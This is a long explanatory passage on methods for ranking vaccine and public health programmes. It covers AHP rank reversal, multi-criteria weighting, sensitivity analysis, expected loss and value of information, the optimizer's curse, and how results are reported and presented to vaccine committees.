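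Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of an existing option could reverse the order of the others. They proposed dividing each score by the highest score instead of by the sum of the scores. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, describe the debate that followed. Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that the new method could also reverse ranks. A year later, Belton and Gear answered that Saaty and Vargas had misunderstood the method, which also required users to change the weights.

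In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called AHP's rankings arbitrary. He proposed fixing this by making the weights and scores refer to the same range, as swing weighting does. The argument continued for decades, and 99 of the 130 papers on rank reversal that Aires and Ferreira reviewed concern AHP.

*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) gives an example that supports the critics' diagnosis. Option A trails option B by 0.477 to 0.523. When option C is added and the weights stay the same, A leads B by 0.346 to 0.321, and C scores 0.333. When Wedley and Wijnmalen adjust the weights to the new scores, B is again ahead of A, by 0.311 to 0.283, and C, which the old weights had placed second, ranks first with 0.406.

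### When the list should affect the choice

Saaty accepted that AHP could reverse ranks but denied that this was always a fault. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he offers a version of the method that preserves ranks, for people with fixed standards. He also gives examples where he thinks the order should change. In one, a woman prefers hat A to hat B until the shop assistant finds another hat just like A. She then buys B because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

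Her choice is reasonable, but it does not justify keeping old weights on a new scale. In Saaty's calculation, the two original hats are equally rare until a copy of A is added, which makes B six times better than A on rareness. The copy makes A less rare, so any method that counts rareness could reverse the order.

The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally in 1993 that the menu of options can rightly affect a choice. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. A menu can also carry information, so someone who would accept tea from an acquaintance may decline it if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

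Something similar can happen with vaccines. If a vaccine is licensed only for girls, a girls-only programme excludes nobody who could receive it. Once the committee can also offer it to boys, the same programme denies them available protection, and some members may like it less. The analyst can record this as an outcome to show why the ranking changed. Z has no such effect on X or Y, so Sen's argument gives no reason to switch to Y.

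In another of Saaty's examples, shoppers who think a $300 product is too expensive may buy it once a similar $1,000 product is placed next to it. A committee has good reason to guard against this effect, because otherwise the maker of one option could win by proposing another. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal does not by itself invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations it suits.

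### Software for ranking new vaccines

The Institute of Medicine rejected AHP largely because new candidate vaccines keep appearing, and adding one could reverse the ranking of the others. In 1985–86 the Institute had ranked vaccines for development by infant deaths averted, or their equivalent in illness, and in 2000 by cost per QALY. Critics thought these measures too narrow, so the Institute's 2012 software, SMART Vaccines, let users choose from 29 attributes, including deaths averted, benefit to children, the chance of eradicating a disease and foreign policy goals.

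To save users work, the first version asked them only to rank their chosen attributes, and a formula turned the ranks into weights. With three attributes, the weights are always 61%, 28% and 11%. Someone who thinks the first attribute matters slightly more than the others gets the same weights as someone who thinks it matters ten times more. The Institute of Medicine describes the formula as an approximation and notes that in many policy settings experts help decision makers work out their own weights.

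The list also allows double counting, because a user who selects deaths averted, cases prevented, QALYs gained and cost per QALY counts many of the same lives several times. The Institute of Medicine replies that cost per QALY is not redundant, because it includes future costs and benefits while the other measures cover a single year. That is a reason to use it instead of the annual measures, not in addition to them. Users who notice the overlap can avoid it by selecting fewer attributes.

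Another objection is that users can adjust the weights until their favourite vaccine ranks first. The National Academies' *New Vaccines and SMART Vaccines* concedes this but argues that the software makes hidden judgements visible, so others can challenge them. That reply is fair as long as users publish their weights, and it would be stronger if users also had to set the weights before seeing the ranking.

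### Ninety-eight diseases in Belgium

*Prioritisation for future surveillance, prevention and control of 98 communicable diseases* (Klamer, Van Goethem et al., 2021) used MCDA to rank diseases rather than programmes. Eighty experts weighted 18 criteria in five groups, and 37 experts scored the diseases. Whooping cough ranked first, followed by HIV, hepatitis C and hepatitis B.

The experts rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 10, without considering a change from its worst level to its best. They rated the criteria within each group and then the groups themselves. Klamer and colleagues multiplied each criterion's rating by its group's rating and divided by the number of criteria in the group, so a criterion in a small group could get a large weight. The two criteria with the highest weights, how easily a disease spreads and how often it requires public health action, were the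 only two in their group.

Without that division, six of the top 20 diseases changed. Klamer and colleagues consider this alternative invalid because they designed the survey for grouped weights, but they accept that the grouping may have influenced the ranking. Wedley and Wijnmalen discuss an extreme case in AHP, where removing a criterion on which two options score the same can reverse their order because its weight goes to the remaining criteria in its group.

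Adding up scores also assumes that the value of one criterion does not depend on another. A deadly disease with no cases in Belgium still gets points for severity, and Klamer and colleagues acknowledge that this can rank such diseases too high. Multiplying severity by the number of cases would avoid this problem.

A numbered list of 98 diseases looks more exact than these methods allow, and a different way of turning survey answers into scores replaced six of the top 20. Klamer and colleagues therefore sorted the diseases into five priority groups and advised readers to give little weight to the order within a group. An option with a total score of 0.8 is not twice as good as one with a score of 0.4. The National Academies compare total scores to temperatures, since 40°F is not twice as hot as 20°F.

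Clinicians gave more weight to the effect on patients than other experts did, but using the weights of clinicians, microbiologists or epidemiologists alone changed at most two of the top 20 diseases. The top 20 therefore depended little on which of these professions supplied the weights. The survey went to professionals, and those who replied were volunteers, so it does not show what patients or the public would have chosen.

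### Putting a weight on fairness

When people disagree about weights, analysts can try a whole range of them and see where the advice changes. Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, did this for COVID-19 vaccination in a city modelled on Melbourne, with 4.4 million people under 70 and 0.6 million aged 70 or over. They counted three things:

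- Total days in hospital, from infection or from side effects of the vaccine.
- Inequality between the age groups in hospital days per person caused by infection.
- Inequality between the age groups in hospital days per person caused by side effects.

With unlimited vaccine, the best plan was to vaccinate everyone, almost regardless of the weight on equality in infection. But when equality in side effects had a weight of more than about 0.1, the best plan was to vaccinate only about 30% of younger people, because serious side effects were three times as common in them. More people then went to hospital overall.

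A weight of 0.1 can have a large effect when it applies to a narrow range. With the model's inputs, inequality in side effects can reach at most about 360 hospital days, while vaccination can prevent more than 40,000 hospital days. With a weight of 0.1 on the first range and 0.9 on the second, one day of inequality counts more than ten times as much as one day in hospital. A committee that saw only the weights could easily think fairness had little influence on the ranking.

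With enough vaccine for only 20% of the population, the recommended plan did not change until the weight on equality in side effects reached about 0.5. It then gave fewer doses to older people, who were in much greater danger from the virus. Zarebski and colleagues doubt that anyone would choose a weight that high in practice. People who choose different weights below 0.5 could disagree about how much this kind of fairness matters and still support the same plan.

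When vaccine was scarce and equality in infection had a very high weight, above 0.8, the best plan vaccinated everyone aged 70 or over and left the remaining 395,000 or so doses unused, because protecting younger people would have widened the gap between the groups. A plan can score better on this measure by making one group worse off, even if nobody else benefits. A committee that objects to this could instead count the burden on the worse-off group, which withholding doses from younger people does not reduce.

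## How secure the ranking is

At £25,000 per QALY, the newer vaccine (C) in the five-option example has a net benefit of £3.75 million, and the older one (A) has £3.0 million. These are best estimates, and the true figures depend on uncertain inputs, such as how long protection lasts. Sensitivity analysis measures how far the inputs can change before the ranking changes, and how likely that is.

### Changing one input or all of them

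In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input and holds the others fixed. The analysis is most useful when it finds the input value at which the best option changes. C loses its lead over A if it gains 320 QALYs instead of 350, or if it costs £5.75 million instead of £5.0 million. A committee can then judge whether errors of that size are plausible.

In *Public health impact of catch-up vaccination or additional booster doses*, McCain, Topazian and colleagues (2026) assumed that older children respond to the malaria vaccine R21 as well as young children do, although trials have found a weaker response in older children. To test how much this assumption mattered, they cut the peak antibody level in children aged five and over to 64% of the original value, and then to 40%. This modestly reduced the benefit per dose but did not change the overall conclusions.

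One-way analysis can miss errors that matter only in combination. C still beats A if it gains 335 QALYs or if it costs £5.4 million, but A is slightly better if both are true.

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, runs every option with those values, and repeats this many times. For example, *Vaccinating children against influenza*, a Dutch study, simulated 1,000 series of 20 flu seasons, each with its own draw of the health and cost inputs.

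The average of these runs can differ from a single run with average inputs. Suppose an epidemic has an R₀ of 2 and a programme is equally likely to protect 40% or 60% of people. The epidemic infects about 19% of the population in the first case and almost nobody in the second, so the average is about 9%. A single run at the average protection of 50% would show almost no infections.

In simpler models, the choice between deterministic analysis, which runs the model once, and probabilistic analysis rarely changes which option is recommended. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model* compared the two methods in 10,000 scenarios with two treatments. When the probabilistic analysis found treatment 1 cost-effective but not dominant, the deterministic analysis favoured treatment 2 in 1.8% of scenarios. When the probabilistic analysis favoured treatment 2 instead, the deterministic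 analysis disagreed in 6.9%.

### Overlapping intervals

One programme can rank reliably above another even when their intervals for net benefit overlap, because the same uncertainty may affect both. Suppose two programmes have average net benefits of £5 million and £6 million, each with a standard deviation of £2 million, mainly because nobody knows how common the disease will be. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from £1.1 million to £8.9 million and from £2.1 million to £9.9 million, but a change in how common the disease is could move both net benefits together and leave the ranking the same.

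But a bad epidemic makes both programmes more valuable, so they share most of their error. The standard deviation of the difference, in millions of pounds, is

√(2² + 2² − 2 × ρ × 2 × 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two net benefits. If ρ is 0.98, the result is £0.4 million. The 95% interval for the difference is then £0.2 million to £1.8 million, and the second programme is better in more than 99% of simulations. If the errors were independent, it would be better in only 64%. As with the typhoid schedules, the analyst has to look at the difference within each simulation, which the Dutch flu study did.

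An English study, *Extending the elderly- and risk-group programme of vaccination against seasonal influenza*, reports overlapping intervals for two programmes. Compared with no vaccination, vaccinating low-risk children aged 2 to 16 had a net benefit of £610 million (interval £145 million to £1,975 million). Vaccinating mainly people in risk groups had a net benefit of £242 million (£28 million to £780 million). Both figures depend on how much flu there is, so the overlap does not show how often the children's programme was better.

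The study's incremental results are more informative. Adding older people to a programme that already covered children and risk groups had a net benefit of only £5 million (−£14 million to £39 million), and it failed to meet a threshold of £25,000 per QALY in 32% of simulations.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two options are equal, even when their errors are independent. *Economic analysis of three interventions of different intensity in improving school implementation* compared ways of getting Australian schools to follow a healthy canteen policy. It took overlapping ICER intervals as a sign of "a strong likelihood that there is no difference in cost-effectiveness". Yet the estimated difference in compliance between two of the interventions was 29 percentage points, with an interval from about zero to 58, so the data were compatible with a very large difference in compliance as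 well as with none.

### The likeliest winner and the best average

An option can be the best choice on average even if it will probably turn out worse than another. Suppose there are three equally likely sets of inputs. A gains 200 QALYs in all three, while C gains 300, 300 or 450, an average of 350. At £25,000 per QALY, the net benefits are:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
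| Net benefit of A | £3.0 million | £3.0 million | £3.0 million | £3.0 million |
| Net benefit of C | £2.5 million | £2.5 million | £6.25 million | £3.75 million |
| Loss from choosing A | £0 | £0 | £3.25 million | £1.08 million |
| Loss from choosing C | £0.5 million | £0.5 million | £0 | £0.33 million |

A is best in two cases out of three, but C has the higher average because it beats A by much more than it trails A in the other cases. The last two rows show the benefit the committee loses if its choice turns out not to be the best. The average of these losses is the expected loss.

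If the committee could find out which case was true before choosing, it would pick A in the first two cases and C in the third, for an average of £4.08 million. Without that knowledge, its best choice is C, which averages £3.75 million. The difference, £0.33 million, is the expected value of perfect information, and it equals C's expected loss.

This is true in general. If NB(*a*, *s*) is the net benefit of option *a* in case *s*, then

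expected loss of *a* = average over *s* of the highest NB in each case − average over *s* of NB(*a*, *s*)

Because the first term is the same for every option, the option with the highest average net benefit has the smallest expected loss. That loss is the value of perfect information.

### Acceptability curves and loss curves

A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the probability that an option is the best one on the list at each threshold. According to *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, it is the most widely used way of presenting uncertainty in these studies. An expected loss curve plots an option's expected loss instead. For A and C, some points on the curves are:

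| Threshold per QALY | Chance that A is best | Chance that C is best | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 67% | 33% | £0.25 million | £1.00 million |
| £20,000 | 67% | 33% | £0.67 million | £0.67 million |
| £25,000 | 67% | 33% | £1.08 million | £0.33 million |
| £35,000 | 0% | 100% | £2.25 million | £0 |

The probabilities are the same at £15,000 and £25,000, although A is the better choice at the lower threshold and C at the higher one. The expected loss curves show the switch because they cross at £20,000, C's ICER compared with A.

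Acceptability curves don't show the size of gains and losses. Whether C's net benefit in the third case were £3.1 million or £60 million, its probability of being best at £25,000 would still be 33%. *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2007) also criticises the curves because very different combinations of cost and effect can produce the same one.

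The cost-effectiveness acceptability frontier partly fixes this. At each threshold, it shows the probability of being cost-effective only for the option with the highest average net benefit, which at £25,000 is C, with 33%. Readers can see which option to choose, but not how much they would lose by choosing another.

Acceptability curves also become hard to read when the list is long. Each option's curve shows the share of simulations in which it ranks first, so similar options split the probability between them. In *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022) applied nine methods to published studies, including one of 37 breast cancer screening options. One screening programme had the highest average net benefit over a range of thresholds, although its chance of being best was below 20%. Such a low probability may mean only that several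 options are almost equally good.

Expected loss curves avoid that problem but don't show how the loss arises. An expected loss of £0.33 million can mean a two-in-three chance of losing £0.5 million, as with C, or a 1% chance of losing £33 million. Wolff and colleagues therefore recommend showing both measures in one chart, using colour for one of them. They rated the charts' readability themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a committee would understand. For a short list, a table like the one above is enough.

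### What better information is worth

The value of perfect information is the most a committee should pay for research. In the example, a £0.5 million study cannot recover its cost through this decision, even if it removes all doubt, though its results might also help other countries. Analysts often calculate the value per person and then have to multiply it by the number of people the decision affects.

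Bradbury, Probert and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns*, applied the method to foot-and-mouth disease. They simulated the British epidemic of 2001 from the day movement restrictions began, and compared vaccinating cattle within 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 km of each infected farm. They did not know three things:

- whether the vaccine would protect 50%, 70% or 90% of cattle;
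- whether immunity would take two, four or six days to develop;
- whether teams could vaccinate 20,000, 35,000 or 50,000 animals a day.

These make 27 combinations, and each ring size got 2,000 simulations per combination. With all 27 weighted equally, the 7 km ring was cheapest, at an average of £891 million, and the 3 km ring most expensive, at £1,167 million. Knowing the right combination in advance would save another £55 million on average. That knowledge would spare 221,900 animals if the aim was to cull fewer, or shorten the outbreak by 4.3 days if the aim was to end it quickly.

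Bradbury and colleagues then calculated the value of learning one input while the other two stayed uncertain. Learning the daily capacity would achieve 96.6% of the possible saving in cost, 89.7% of that in animals and 88.7% of that in days. Learning how fast immunity develops would save nothing, because the ring size that is best on average would be the same whatever the answer.

Information has value here only if it can change the choice. Vaccination capacity can change the best ring size. When teams could vaccinate only 20,000 animals a day, rings of 5 or 7 km did best, because a larger ring takes so long to cover that the virus may escape in the meantime. At 50,000 a day, rings of 10 or 15 km did better. The vaccine's efficacy affects the size of the epidemic but seldom the best ring size. This helps governments because they can learn about capacity through planning, whereas testing vaccines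 in livestock is expensive.

The £55 million may be too high, because Bradbury and colleagues gave all the values equal weight even though they considered the middle ones most realistic. The more confident a government already is about its capacity, the less it gains from finding out what it is. Capacity is also partly a choice, since a government could hire more vaccinators, and the value of doing so is separate from the value of knowing how many it has.

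### When a committee may reject the highest average

Choosing the option with the highest average net benefit assumes that the decision maker is neutral about risk. *Bayesian methods in health technology assessment*, a set of seminar slides, points out that this assumption is "not necessarily true". A large health service has good reason to be nearly neutral if it runs many programmes whose risks are unrelated, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across them.

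In the three-case example, caution is a poor reason to reject C, because the committee risks £0.5 million for a one-in-three chance of gaining £3.25 million. But suppose C's net benefit could be −£9 million, £10 million or £10.25 million, perhaps because the vaccine may have a serious side effect. The average is still £3.75 million, and C is now best in two cases out of three. A small country that could not absorb the loss, or could not stop the programme in time, might reasonably choose A. To decide, it needs the spread of each option's results as well as the difference between them.

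JCVI builds some caution into its rules. *Optimising age coverage of seasonal influenza vaccination in England* explains that a programme must meet the usual £20,000 threshold on average costs and benefits, and must have at most a 10% chance of its ICER exceeding £30,000. In the original example, C only just passes, because its ICER compared with A is £20,000 on average and £30,000 in its two worse cases.

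The 10% rule limits the chance of buying a programme that is poor value, but it does not account for how poor the value could be. It also does not account for the risk that the committee turns down a programme that would have done a lot of good.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose five programmes are equally good, and the estimate of each one's net benefit has an independent error with a standard deviation of £1 million. The programme ranked first is probably one whose error was large and positive. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five is about £1.16 million too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Similarly, when firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is often the one that most underestimated its costs.

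Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error, which is zero on average.

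The bias depends on the list and on the errors:

- With two equally good options it is £0.56 million, and with ten it is £1.54 million.
- It shrinks when the options really differ. With three options whose true values are £1 million apart, it is £0.54 million, and the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave £0.22 million because of a mistake in its simulation, as Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.
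- It also shrinks when the options share their errors. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the bias for equally good options is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at 0.9 the £1.16 million falls to about £0.37 million.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. That is true of the choice among the five programmes, since all are equally good. But the committee must also decide whether to buy any of them. If each has a true net benefit of −£0.5 million, the winner's estimate will average about £0.66 million, and the committee will often buy a programme when buying none would be better.

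The choice among programmes can go wrong too, if some estimates are less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement made beforehand about how good such programmes usually are. If the true values of similar programmes have mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate *V* has an error with standard deviation σ, then with normal distributions

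corrected estimate = *m* + (*V* − *m*) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Suppose similar programmes have an average net benefit of £2 million, with a standard deviation of £1 million:

| Programme | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | £4.0 million | £2.0 million | 0.2 | £2.4 million |
| Q | £3.5 million | £0.5 million | 0.8 | £3.2 million |

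P has the higher estimate, but the evidence for it is so weak that Q is the better choice. If both errors had the same standard deviation, the correction would lower the two estimates without changing their order.

If the prior is right, the corrected estimate of the winner is no longer too high on average. Ben-Haim objects that analysts may have no good source for the prior. He suggests asking instead how large the errors can be before an option falls below the minimum result the committee would accept. If that minimum is £2.5 million, P's estimate can be wrong by 0.75 standard deviations and Q's by two, so Q is safer. P is safer only if the minimum is above about £3.3 million.

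With plenty of data, a rough prior may be good enough. Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a new version of the correction beat existing methods in simulations and on data from the technology company Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A vaccine committee has far fewer past decisions to learn from than Meta does.

### Options and uncertainties outside the analysis

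All these measures cover only the options on the list and the uncertainties in the model. If the three-case example had left out C and compared A only with no vaccination, the choice of A would have looked completely secure at £25,000 per QALY. A would have had a 100% chance of being best, and its expected loss and the value of perfect information would both have been zero.

A short list of options can therefore produce curves that make the ranking look secure. CEMIPP's *Review of Cost-Effectiveness Methodology for Immunisation Programmes and Procurements* (2016), written for the UK Department of Health, asks analysts to compare the options "among which the best is likely to be found".

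The reported range of uncertainty can also be too narrow. In the malaria study, the intervals came from 50 draws of the inputs to the transmission model, while the vaccine inputs stayed at their median values. The intervals therefore leave out uncertainty about how well the vaccine works, which McCain and colleagues examined only in part, through separate tests. Bradbury and colleagues varied how many cattle teams could vaccinate each day but not how much vaccine was in stock. Porphyre, Rich and Auty (2018), in *Assessing the Economic Impact of Vaccine Availability*, treat the size of the stock and delays in replacing it as a key uncertainty for an outbreak in Scotland.

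Probabilistic analysis of one model doesn't account for errors in the model's structure, and such errors may explain why several models of the same programme disagree. For example, a static model can rank the same option first in all 10,000 runs with different inputs, but none of those runs will include herd protection.

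## Reporting the comparison to decision makers

A committee can notice that a model leaves out herd protection, or that a list of options leaves out a cheaper vaccine, only if the analysts describe the model and the list in enough detail. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) provides a 28-item reporting checklist for any study of the costs and effects of health programmes. WHO's guidance on modelling is mainly for people who read such studies, but it also lists what modellers should report.

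| What the committee needs | CHEERS 2022 | WHO's 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Item 3: the study question and its relevance to policy | Check that the modelling question matches the policy question |
| Every option, and why any was dropped | Item 7: the options compared and why the authors chose them | Report the scenarios considered; ask whether an alternative would do better |
| Outcomes counted | Item 11: the measures of benefit and harm | Report the outputs measured |
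| Outcomes known to be missing | Item 26: limitations, and ethical or equity concerns not captured | Report any limitations |
| Total cost and effect of each option | Item 23: average costs and outcomes | No separate item |
| Correct increments | Item 23: the "most appropriate overall measure" | See a separate WHO guide to economic evaluation |
| Uncertainty about the choice | Items 20 and 24: methods and effect on the findings | Ask whether results change qualitatively |
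| Funding and conflicts of interest | Items 27 and 28 | Not on the reporting list |

Neither document requires a complete list of options. A study that compares one vaccine with no vaccine can satisfy item 7 by giving a reason for that choice. The longer guidance behind the checklist also suggests that authors consider listing all potentially relevant comparators and explain why they left out a more common, cheaper or more effective one.

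Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO) is stricter. Its *Modelling methods for predicting epidemiological and health economic effects of vaccinations* (2024) says that a model should include every relevant way of preventing or treating the disease, and that analysts should justify any omissions. Most of the pneumococcal studies that left out a relevant option would not have met this standard. But analysts still have to decide what is relevant, and STIKO repeats a 2010 government report's view that countries very rarely have two vaccines to choose from, which is a poor assumption for pneumococcal disease or HPV.

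An analyst can meet the stricter standard with a short table of dropped options. For the HPV committee, one row might read "one dose of vaccine B: licensed for two doses only; reconsider if the licence or WHO's advice changes".

CHEERS covers the clarity of a study's reporting rather than the quality of its methods, so a study with a bad comparator can meet the standard by describing it clearly. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage readers from using the checklist to score studies. In a sample of 50 articles that cited the original 2013 version, only 42% had used it appropriately. WHO still links to that version, although Husereau and colleagues say that nobody should use it any more. An author who follows the link will miss a new item on whether the team wrote an analysis plan and where to find it. With the plan, a committee can check whether the analysts dropped any options or outcomes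 after seeing the results.

Authors could also make the most common error in the cancer screening studies, comparing every option with no screening and calling the results ICERs, and still consider Item 23 complete. Readers can correct this error if the report gives total costs and QALYs for each option. STIKO asks for absolute figures as well as ICERs, with and without discounting, and for ICERs at several points in time. In the chickenpox case, a committee would have learned more from figures at 50 and 100 years than from one figure for all future years.

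### WHO's questions for readers

WHO gives committees a set of questions to ask about a model's results, including:

- Over what period did the modellers measure the effects?
- Which assumptions did they vary?
- Did they explore the full range of uncertainty in the most important inputs?
- Do the main results change qualitatively within that range?

The last question is the most useful for a ranking. A change is qualitative if it alters the advice, such as by putting A ahead of C in the five-option example.

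In WHO's worked example, a committee finds a published HPV model in which the options stay in the same order when either the vaccine's effectiveness or the rate at which lesions become cancer is varied. WHO says the committee can therefore have more confidence in the model. That is reasonable for those two inputs, but the model covers only girls, and the committee also wants to know about boys.

WHO's advice on intervals is less sound. According to WHO, overlapping intervals suggest that one scenario may not be better than another, and non-overlapping intervals suggest that one is. But overlapping intervals can hide a consistent difference, as the typhoid and influenza studies showed, and non-overlapping intervals can give false confidence. In the HPV example, the interval for one dose at age 9–10 does not overlap the others after 100 years, but the intervals are too narrow because the model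 leaves out uncertainty in its input data. The example also models 80% coverage but refers to 90% in its advice.

### Four ways to show the same results

Analysts could show the committee the five-option example as a ranked list, a table of outcomes, a graph or a grid of coloured ranks.

At £25,000 per QALY, the ranked list is C, A, E, D, B, no vaccination. The list is quick to read and easy to repeat to a minister. But readers cannot see that E's net benefit is only £0.25 million below A's, while that of no vaccination is £2.0 million below B's, and they may not realise that the order depends on the threshold. Printing the threshold and each option's net benefit solves most of these problems.

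A table of options and outcomes lets readers check the calculations. It can also include outcomes that nobody has converted into money or QALYs, such as extra clinic visits. However, readers have to work out the increments themselves. Extended dominance rules out B, but the committee can't see this from B's row alone, where £4.5 million for 260 QALYs looks like a sensible compromise. Readers may also divide each option's cost by its QALYs, which gives the misleading average ratios.

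On a cost-effectiveness plane, each option is a point, with QALYs on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical. The slope of the line between two points is the ICER of one option compared with the other. The efficiency frontier runs from no vaccination through A and C to D and gets steeper at each step. B is £1.3 million above the line from A to C, so it is easy to see that B is ruled out by extended dominance.

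Readers can also see net benefit if the analyst draws a line from the origin with a slope of £25,000 per QALY. At 350 QALYs the line reaches £8.75 million. C lies £3.75 million below it, and that distance is C's net benefit. Without the line, readers can see which options are on the frontier but not which to choose. The plane also cannot show a third outcome. If the analyst plots every simulation as a dot, the dots for A and C may overlap even when C has the higher net benefit in nearly every run. Readers cannot see that advantage because the plot doesn't show which dots come from the same run.

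A rank-coloured table shades each cell by the option's rank, for example from dark green for first to red for last. In the table below, numbers replace the colours, and each column ranks the options by net benefit at a different threshold.

| Option | £15,000 per QALY | £25,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
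| D | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The colours make it obvious that C never falls below second place. But B has the same colour in the first three columns, although its net benefit rises from −£0.6 million to £2.0 million and then £5.9 million. It is worse than doing nothing at £15,000 and much better at £25,000. The colours also make every step between places look equally large.

For a committee with a known threshold, the outcomes table with a column for net benefit is probably the best main exhibit, because it gives the size of each difference and members can check it. The plane is a good second exhibit when members disagree about the threshold.

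### What policymakers say they want

Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, interviewed 27 people in 12 countries and Hong Kong who had worked on COVID-19 modelling or used it. Nearly all stressed the importance of simple graphics. Interviewees in several countries said policymakers absorbed results well when modellers presented them as options, for example by showing what would happen to hospital beds under each of three policies. Many policymakers also valued tables.

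Some of the advice also applies to comparisons of fixed options. Interviewees wanted charts of different scenarios to have the same vertical axis, so that each scenario was presented fairly. Where the axis starts can greatly change how large a difference looks. In a bar chart of net benefit, C's bar is about 1.9 times as tall as B's if the axis starts at zero, but 4.5 times as tall if it starts at £1.5 million.

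Modelling teams disagreed about how to show uncertainty. Many stopped showing a median because policymakers fixated on the exact number. Modellers in New Zealand instead drew 10 to 15 possible epidemic curves. But South Korean officials found multiple estimates hard to interpret and asked whether cases were going up or down, so the modellers there went back to a single best estimate. A committee that ranks options by average net benefit needs the average, but modellers can also show it the range of the difference between the two leading options.

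Interviewees also warned that officials pass results on to other officials, who have to explain them again. A caveat in a footnote may be left out when this happens, so the analyst should put "at £25,000 per QALY" in the same sentence as the top-ranked option.

These are preferences, and people can like a chart that they misread. Fifteen of the 27 interviewees were modellers, and most of the discussion was about epidemic curves rather than costs and QALYs. Hadley and colleagues call for surveys that measure understanding. In the meantime, analysts can show a draft to a few people outside the project and ask them which option is best, by how much, and what would change the answer.

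### How committees combine the results with other evidence

WHO describes an evidence-to-decision table that many vaccine committees use. It starts with a question that names the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes. Members then record a judgement and the evidence for it on each criterion, including benefits and harms, certainty of the evidence, people's values, resource use, equity, acceptability and feasibility. The table ends with a recommendation and the reasons for it.

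In a table comparing C with A, the model would supply the 150 extra QALYs under benefits and the extra £3.0 million under resource use. For most of the remaining rows, the committee would need other evidence, such as a survey of parents or advice from the nurses who would give the vaccine.

The format suits a choice between two options better than a choice among six. One of WHO's example modelling questions is whether the United Kingdom should change from two doses of HPV vaccine to one. A committee that asks only whether to introduce D instead of no vaccination can fill in every row correctly and never discuss C. It should either give each listed option its own column or use the full comparison to choose which pair to discuss.

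Committees usually rate certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for judging trials, observational studies and reviews. WHO notes that no standard criteria exist for rating model estimates, so committee members have to judge the model's inputs and structure separately. They should also avoid counting the same evidence twice, because a model that uses a trial's estimate of vaccine efficacy does not independently confirm that estimate.

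STIKO first weighs the medical benefits and risks of vaccination, including herd protection and side effects. If it favours vaccination, it then uses the economic results to find the most efficient strategy and checks whether that strategy is practical. The medical assessment has priority, so costs mainly affect how Germany vaccinates rather than whether it does. STIKO prefers to commission and closely monitor its own models because outside models are complex and often not transparent.

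Germany has no official threshold, so the second step is incomplete. If "most efficient" means the lowest ICER, the committee would choose A in the five-option example, even if it were willing to pay for the extra health from C. Members still have to decide how much to pay for health, whether or not they write the figure down.

### COVID-19 vaccination in the United States

In *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, Loo, Lessler and Truelove (2025) report how nine modelling teams compared three policies for the year from April 2024: no vaccine recommendation, a recommendation for people at high risk only, and one for everyone eligible. The teams modelled each policy with the virus escaping existing immunity at 20% and at 50% a year, giving six scenarios. The table gives their pooled estimates. Those for extending the recommendation from high-risk groups to everyone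 eligible assume the 50% rate.

| Recommendation | Hospitalisations averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk groups only | 76,000 | 7,000 |
| Everyone eligible | about 104,000 | about 9,000 |

The last row is derived. ReachMD's *Why Vaccination Strategy Matters* gives the effect of vaccinating high-risk groups, with an interval of 34,000 to 118,000 hospitalisations averted. According to the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which organised the work, recommending the vaccine to everyone would avert a further 28,000 hospitalisations (13,000 to 43,000) and 2,000 deaths (800 to 3,000). People aged 65 and over account for 11,000 of those further hospitalisations and half of the deaths. The high-risk policy already covered them, so this part of the gain comes from herd protection.

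Projected total hospitalisations under a universal recommendation ranged from 400,000 to 1.2 million, so the intervals for the two policies' totals must overlap almost completely. But the interval for the difference between the totals is well above zero.

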